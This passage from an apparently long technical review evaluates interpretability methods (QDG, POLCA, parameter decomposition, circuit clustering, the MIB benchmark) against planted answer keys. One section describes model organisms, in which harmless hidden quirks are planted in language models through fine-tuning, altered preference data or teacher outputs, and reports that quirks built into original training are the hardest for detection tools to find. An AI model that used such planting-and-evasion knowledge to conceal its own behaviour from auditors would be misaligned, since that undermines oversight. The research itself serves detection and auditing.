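The same researchers tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. They accepted any token with a loss below one bit, meaning a probability above one half. One of the 400 clusters contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", which anyone could find by counting phrases in the stories. Others contained the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later" and the quotation mark that opens a character's speech. A more interesting cluster contained nouns already mentioned in the story, such as "sunflower" or "wagon", so its members shared a rule rather than a particular word.

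POLCA, which splits each sample's loss curve among directions in weight space before clustering, also gives readable groups on English. For *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, the researchers trained a three-layer, 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, which gave them the frequent checkpoints POLCA needs. They followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and dropped four directions along which the average loss rose. In each remaining direction, they also dropped the tokens whose own loss rose, on average slightly more than half.

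To label the clusters, they tagged each predicted token and the three tokens before it with parts of speech. They called a label simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of a cluster's samples. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases in lists.

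The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge without knowing how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label, because a direction can have several clusters and only one had to qualify. The researchers also refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. In the addition test, they could compute recall because they knew which digits involved a carry. They had no list of known skills for Wikipedia, so they could not count the ones POLCA missed.

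Bushnaq and colleagues produced a much longer list. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and applied adversarial parameter decomposition to its 24 weight matrices. They allowed 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in the text. The first layer had 3,709 pieces, while the second had only 848.

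Most pieces mattered on recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, a piece typically spanned several heads, so searching one head at a time would have split it up. Two pieces in the second layer together detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also traced how the pieces work together to choose between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and to close brackets.

They then used what they had learned to rewrite by hand a part of the model that helps predict emotions, and the model changed as they expected. This is better evidence than a readable list, because someone with a wrong account of those weights would probably have failed. But they demonstrated this only once, on a part of the model they chose.

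### Whether the output is right

Without known skills to compare against, researchers can still check a method's output against a theory or look for cases where it fails. Michaud and colleagues compared the sizes of QDG's clusters with a prediction from the quanta hypothesis, which assumes that models learn discrete skills in order of frequency. Across six Pythia models, average loss fell as model size to the power −0.083, excluding a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. Under the hypothesis, this implies that skill frequency falls as rank to the power −1.083, so cluster size should drop about 12-fold between the 100th and 1,000th largest clusters. They measured a slope of about −1.24 over that range, which corresponds to a drop of about 17-fold.

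Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the measurement at 0.2 or more and regard the result as roughly compatible with the theory. The planted test is less reassuring. On sparse parity, QDG returned a slope of −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. That error is larger than the gap between the measured and predicted slopes on Pythia, and in the opposite direction. If QDG also made the Pythia slope too shallow by 0.3, the true value would be about −1.54, far from the prediction. There is no good reason to make that correction, since the bias may differ between the two networks, but the bias on a language model is unknown.

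The slope would be weak evidence even if it had matched exactly. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Most of the Pythia clusters contained predictions of just one token each, so a method that sorted tokens by identity might also give a slope near −1. The theory also concerns how often a model uses each skill across all text, whereas QDG clustered only the filtered tokens.

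Bushnaq and colleagues stress-tested their decomposition by removing parts of it and measuring the loss on held-out text. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 when they removed only the unexplained remainder and kept every piece at full strength. It rose to 2.84 when they removed random amounts of the pieces that the method had marked as unneeded. That increase is modest, but the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 about 27% of the way through its training.

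Then they searched for harmful combinations of the same supposedly unneeded pieces. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. If these figures are in nats, the worst combinations made the model confidently wrong, because a model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

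Random ablation alone would have missed this. It was the test built into stochastic parameter decomposition, the earlier method that had recovered the planted pieces in several toy networks. A rough calculation suggests why the problem didn't show up in those networks. Suppose that each of N unneeded pieces can push the output a small, equal distance up or down. When random amounts of them are removed, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical change grows with √N. An adversary can choose the amounts so that the pushes add up, so the worst change grows with N and is about 1.7√N times the typical one. That ratio is about 3.5 for the five-feature toy network with one feature active, which leaves four unneeded pieces, and about 170 for the language model, which has roughly 9,800 unneeded pieces at each position.

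The toy networks were thus too small to show the difference between an objective that guards against typical ablations and one that guards against all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody had previously measured how robust decompositions from the stochastic method are to adversarial ablation. They trained their own decomposition against such ablations, so their results do not show how the older objective would have fared. There is also no agreed threshold for sufficient robustness. They call their decomposition somewhat robust to 20 steps and not at all robust to 160, but they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

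### Partial answer keys inside real models

Another way to check an output is to give a real model a dataset whose composition is known. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding and got a single circuit. It had high faithfulness on both tasks, which did not reveal the mixture. The same happened with other pairs of tasks and in the other models they tried. Between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from the circuits for the separate tasks.

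They address this by grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they use EAP-IG to estimate how much each edge contributes to the answer, and record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress each record to 20 numbers and cluster the examples by these numbers. They choose the number of clusters by comparing the clustering with what unstructured data would give.

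On all three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. The GPT-2 mixture combined indirect object identification, in which the model must supply the right name, with the completion of repeated sequences. The method split it into seven clusters, four of name examples and three of sequence examples. Each task came in three variants, but the name clusters matched the variants only partly, and the sequence clusters not at all. Purity would be perfect here, even though the method produced seven clusters for two tasks.

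Each circuit that Rai and colleagues found from these clusters worked on its own task and scored near zero on almost all examples of the other. When they split the data at random instead, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both, so the grouping does make a difference. But a sentence about John and Mary looks nothing like a repeated sequence of tokens, so anyone could have sorted the examples without a network, just as they could sort sparse parity examples by reading the control bits.

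Variants of a single task make a harder test. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants, changing, for instance, the number of people in a sentence or the position of the box in question. They found a circuit for each variant and tested the circuits on related variants, comparing 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. Those seven pairs are their best evidence that a model handles one task by different mechanisms.

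For those seven pairs, the method was given the number of variants because it otherwise made too many clusters. It then placed all of the name examples, and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples, in clusters dominated by one variant. Random assignment would give 50%. The resulting circuits separated the two variants clearly in four pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random splits showed some separation in two. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

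Rai and colleagues know which variant each example belongs to, but not which mechanism the model uses for it. They do not treat the transfer results as ground truth either. If the clusters do not match the variants, the method may be wrong, or the model may use the same mechanism for different variants.

The same doubt affects a test of carrying in addition. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) assumed that language models adding two-digit numbers compute whether to carry a one, and looked for the part of the internal state that holds this value. They tested each candidate part with interchange interventions. With the best method, which learns from the assumed variable, the output of Llama-3.1 8B matched the prediction in 54% of cases averaged over the layers, and in 65% in the best layer. The average was 47% when choosing among individual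 neurons and 38% when choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance.

POLCA had isolated carrying almost perfectly in a small transformer trained only on addition. The results do not conflict, because one test requires finding a group of samples and the other requires finding a place in the network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these language models may have no single carry variable, or may store it in a form that their methods cannot find. A skill that is naturally listed as separate for a toy network may not be a separate skill in a language model that gives the same answers.

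### Planting known behaviours in language models

Researchers can also add a known behaviour to a language model by training it further. They call the result a model organism and use it to test whether interpretability tools can uncover the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it matters how the behaviour is added. It uses three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

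They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these train a finished model further on one of three kinds of data: sample conversations, invented documents that contain the quirk, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it. Each kind is used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they altered some of the data in the stage of the model's original training that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This method is the closest to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. With two base models of about a billion parameters and some repeat runs, they had 61 models in all.

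A strongly expressed quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the model that had the quirk built into its original training. They then tried four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For steering, they added the average difference between the altered and original models' activations and looked at how the text changed. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into words.

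How easily the tools found a quirk still varied widely with how it was planted. Which planting methods made quirks easiest to find could also change with the quirk, the base model, or the tool. The most consistent result was that quirks built into the original training were usually among the hardest to find.

Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The submarine quirk was generally harder to find in models trained on synthetic conversations than in those trained on existing ones. Changing just the order of the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to find.

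They also trained fresh models of a different design on conversations produced by models with planted quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these students, compared with 41% in models of the same design that had learned it directly. The rate was lowest, at about 6%, for students whose teachers had been trained on pairs of answers. Quirks may be harder to identify in students because the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace, while a student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary writing.

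This study does not test whether a method can list a model's mechanisms, because the answer key names only a behaviour and nobody knows which weights produce it. The rankings that failed to transfer compare ways to plant a quirk rather than tools. The study also uses small models and only three quirks. Even so, the result matters for planted skills because it shows that two networks can behave alike and still differ greatly in how readable they are. Each test of a discovery method on sparse parity or on a SIIT transformer uses one way of planting, so its score may depend as much on that choice as on the method.

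Most of the tools' successes also required the original model for comparison. Someone who wants to list the skills of a pretrained model has no earlier version that lacks them.

### Whether the ranking of methods holds

MIB provides the most direct comparison of method rankings because it includes one transformer with a planted circuit alongside its pretrained models. Mueller and colleagues trained this transformer with SIIT, following Gupta and colleagues, to perform a simplified version of indirect object identification. They scored ten circuit-finding methods on it by the area under the ROC curve for the planted edges. On the pretrained models, where the correct circuit isn't known, they measured the average distance from perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

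The table shows the planted network next to three cases in which all ten were run. "Names" means indirect object identification, and "choice" means multiple-choice questions about object colours.

| Method | Planted, ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
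| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask on edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP, values from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Node patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
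| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The ranking of methods on the planted network has a rank correlation of 0.65 with their ranking on Qwen for the names task and 0.55 for multiple choice. With GPT-2 on the names task, the correlation is about zero, largely because of exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients. That method ranked first on GPT-2 and last on the planted network. Without it, the correlation with GPT-2 is about 0.35, but with so few methods, chance alone often produces correlations of that size.

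Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact edge patching did poorly because it is slow, so they could run it only on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, so it misses combined effects. But too few examples should pull the ROC area towards 0.5. An area of 0.28 means planted edges usually ranked below the others, so something about the network or the scoring must have systematically lowered their rank.

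Part of the disagreement may arise because one measure counts planted edges and the other measures behaviour. Tan and colleagues had already found that the two gave different results within InterpBench. The misranked pairs that Geng and colleagues report are another reason to be cautious about using faithfulness as a stand-in for the right answer. A fair test of whether rankings carry over would use more than one planted network and score each by both measures.

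No testbed's ranking of methods could match the rankings on every language model, because those rankings differ from one another. GPT-2 and Qwen perform the same task in two of the columns, and their rankings have a correlation of only 0.47. Qwen's rankings on its two tasks are much closer, at 0.88. Still, the activation version of EAP-IG is at or near the top everywhere, and plain node patching is always in the lower half. Information flow routes, which compare the directions of vectors without any intervention, tied with a good method on the planted network but were close to random on Qwen.

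Later work has added little to this comparison. Three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits to a shared task built on MIB. The results table in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) has no score on the planted network for any of their entries. One of the methods scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the names task, its distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen, where random scores get about 0.72. Arad and colleagues report that combining the scores of several methods worked especially well, but testing whether the combinations find more of the right edges would require a planted circuit.

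These methods all start from a named task. There is even less evidence for unsupervised methods. SynthSAEBench provides a shared testbed for sparse autoencoders, but results are mixed on whether its rankings carry over. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's MLP layers using a few active features at a time. With each method trained in its usual way, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. When they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, the decomposition was no longer consistently better, although it adapted better to objectives it had not been trained on. So even on one language model, the methods' ranking depends on how they are compared.

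### How language models differ from the testbeds

The largest sparse parity test had 500 skills, and about 65 of them accounted for 91% of the samples. Language models probably spread their use over far more skills. If the quanta hypothesis held exactly for Pythia and the power law continued forever, the 500 most frequent skills would account for only about 43% of uses, and reaching 91% would take roughly two trillion skills. The power law must stop somewhere, so two trillion is not an estimate of how many skills a model has. But a method that finds only common skills would do well on sparse parity and could miss most of what a language model does.

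Most tokens in ordinary text also seem to be polygenic. Bushnaq and colleagues' model needed about 205 pieces at a typical position. Those pieces aren't skills in the same sense, and many may do routine work for every token. But a method that puts each token in one group leaves out most of what goes into predicting it.

In sparse parity, a trained network has usually either learned a skill or not, so an answer key can list the skills that are present. Losses on individual tokens in the Pythia models do not fall into learned and unlearned groups. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat what models learn as smooth than to assume that nearly every token depends on many discrete skills. If learning is gradual, a key that marks each skill as present or absent cannot correctly describe a half-learned skill.

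Researchers also disagree on what to count. QDG returned 400 groups of tokens for one small language model, a number the user chose. Parameter decomposition returned 9,972 rank-one matrices for another, but that number depends on how finely one divides the weights, since several matrices may belong to one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a procedure for joining such matrices, but rarely used it because they could usually interpret the matrices one by one. That is a sensible way to study a model, but it means that what counts as a part depends on how easily people can interpret it.

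Running both methods on the same model would at least show whether tokens in the same QDG cluster tend to depend on the same pieces of weight. Agreement would be hard to explain if both lists were wrong in unrelated ways, though it would not prove either one right.

### Why a cheap test can still be worth failing

One can still defend planted tests despite these differences. If a method can't find 500 parities in a network with one hidden layer, it is unlikely to list the skills of a language model, and the test takes little computing time. Michaud and colleagues' training runs on sparse parity took between a few minutes and a few hours on one GPU. Planted tests save even more effort in checking the results, because a program can check the members of every cluster at once, whereas a person has to read 400 clusters from Pythia and still can't tell which skills are missing. Mueller and colleagues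 included a planted circuit in MIB because they otherwise had no practical way to check whether a method had found all the relevant parts.

Toy cases can also show which faults to look for elsewhere. In the five-feature network, one rank-one piece can serve two features that point in nearly opposite directions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in some of their decompositions, where a piece had two unrelated functions depending on the sign of its input.

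This defence holds only if the planted case is easier in the respects that matter to the method. In MIB, for example, exact edge patching had the best score on GPT-2, but a researcher who used the planted network to screen methods would have rejected it. Rejecting it may have been right, since the GPT-2 score measures behaviour and the method did poorly on Qwen. But one planted network isn't enough to tell, because SIIT may have made it unusual in a way that affects the method.

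A failure therefore counts for more if it recurs in networks built in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues give similar advice for model organisms: benchmarks should vary the training method, the data and the base model, and nobody should rely on the result from any single one. Work on grouping methods has not yet reached that stage, since even QDG's clusters on sparse parity still have no membership score.
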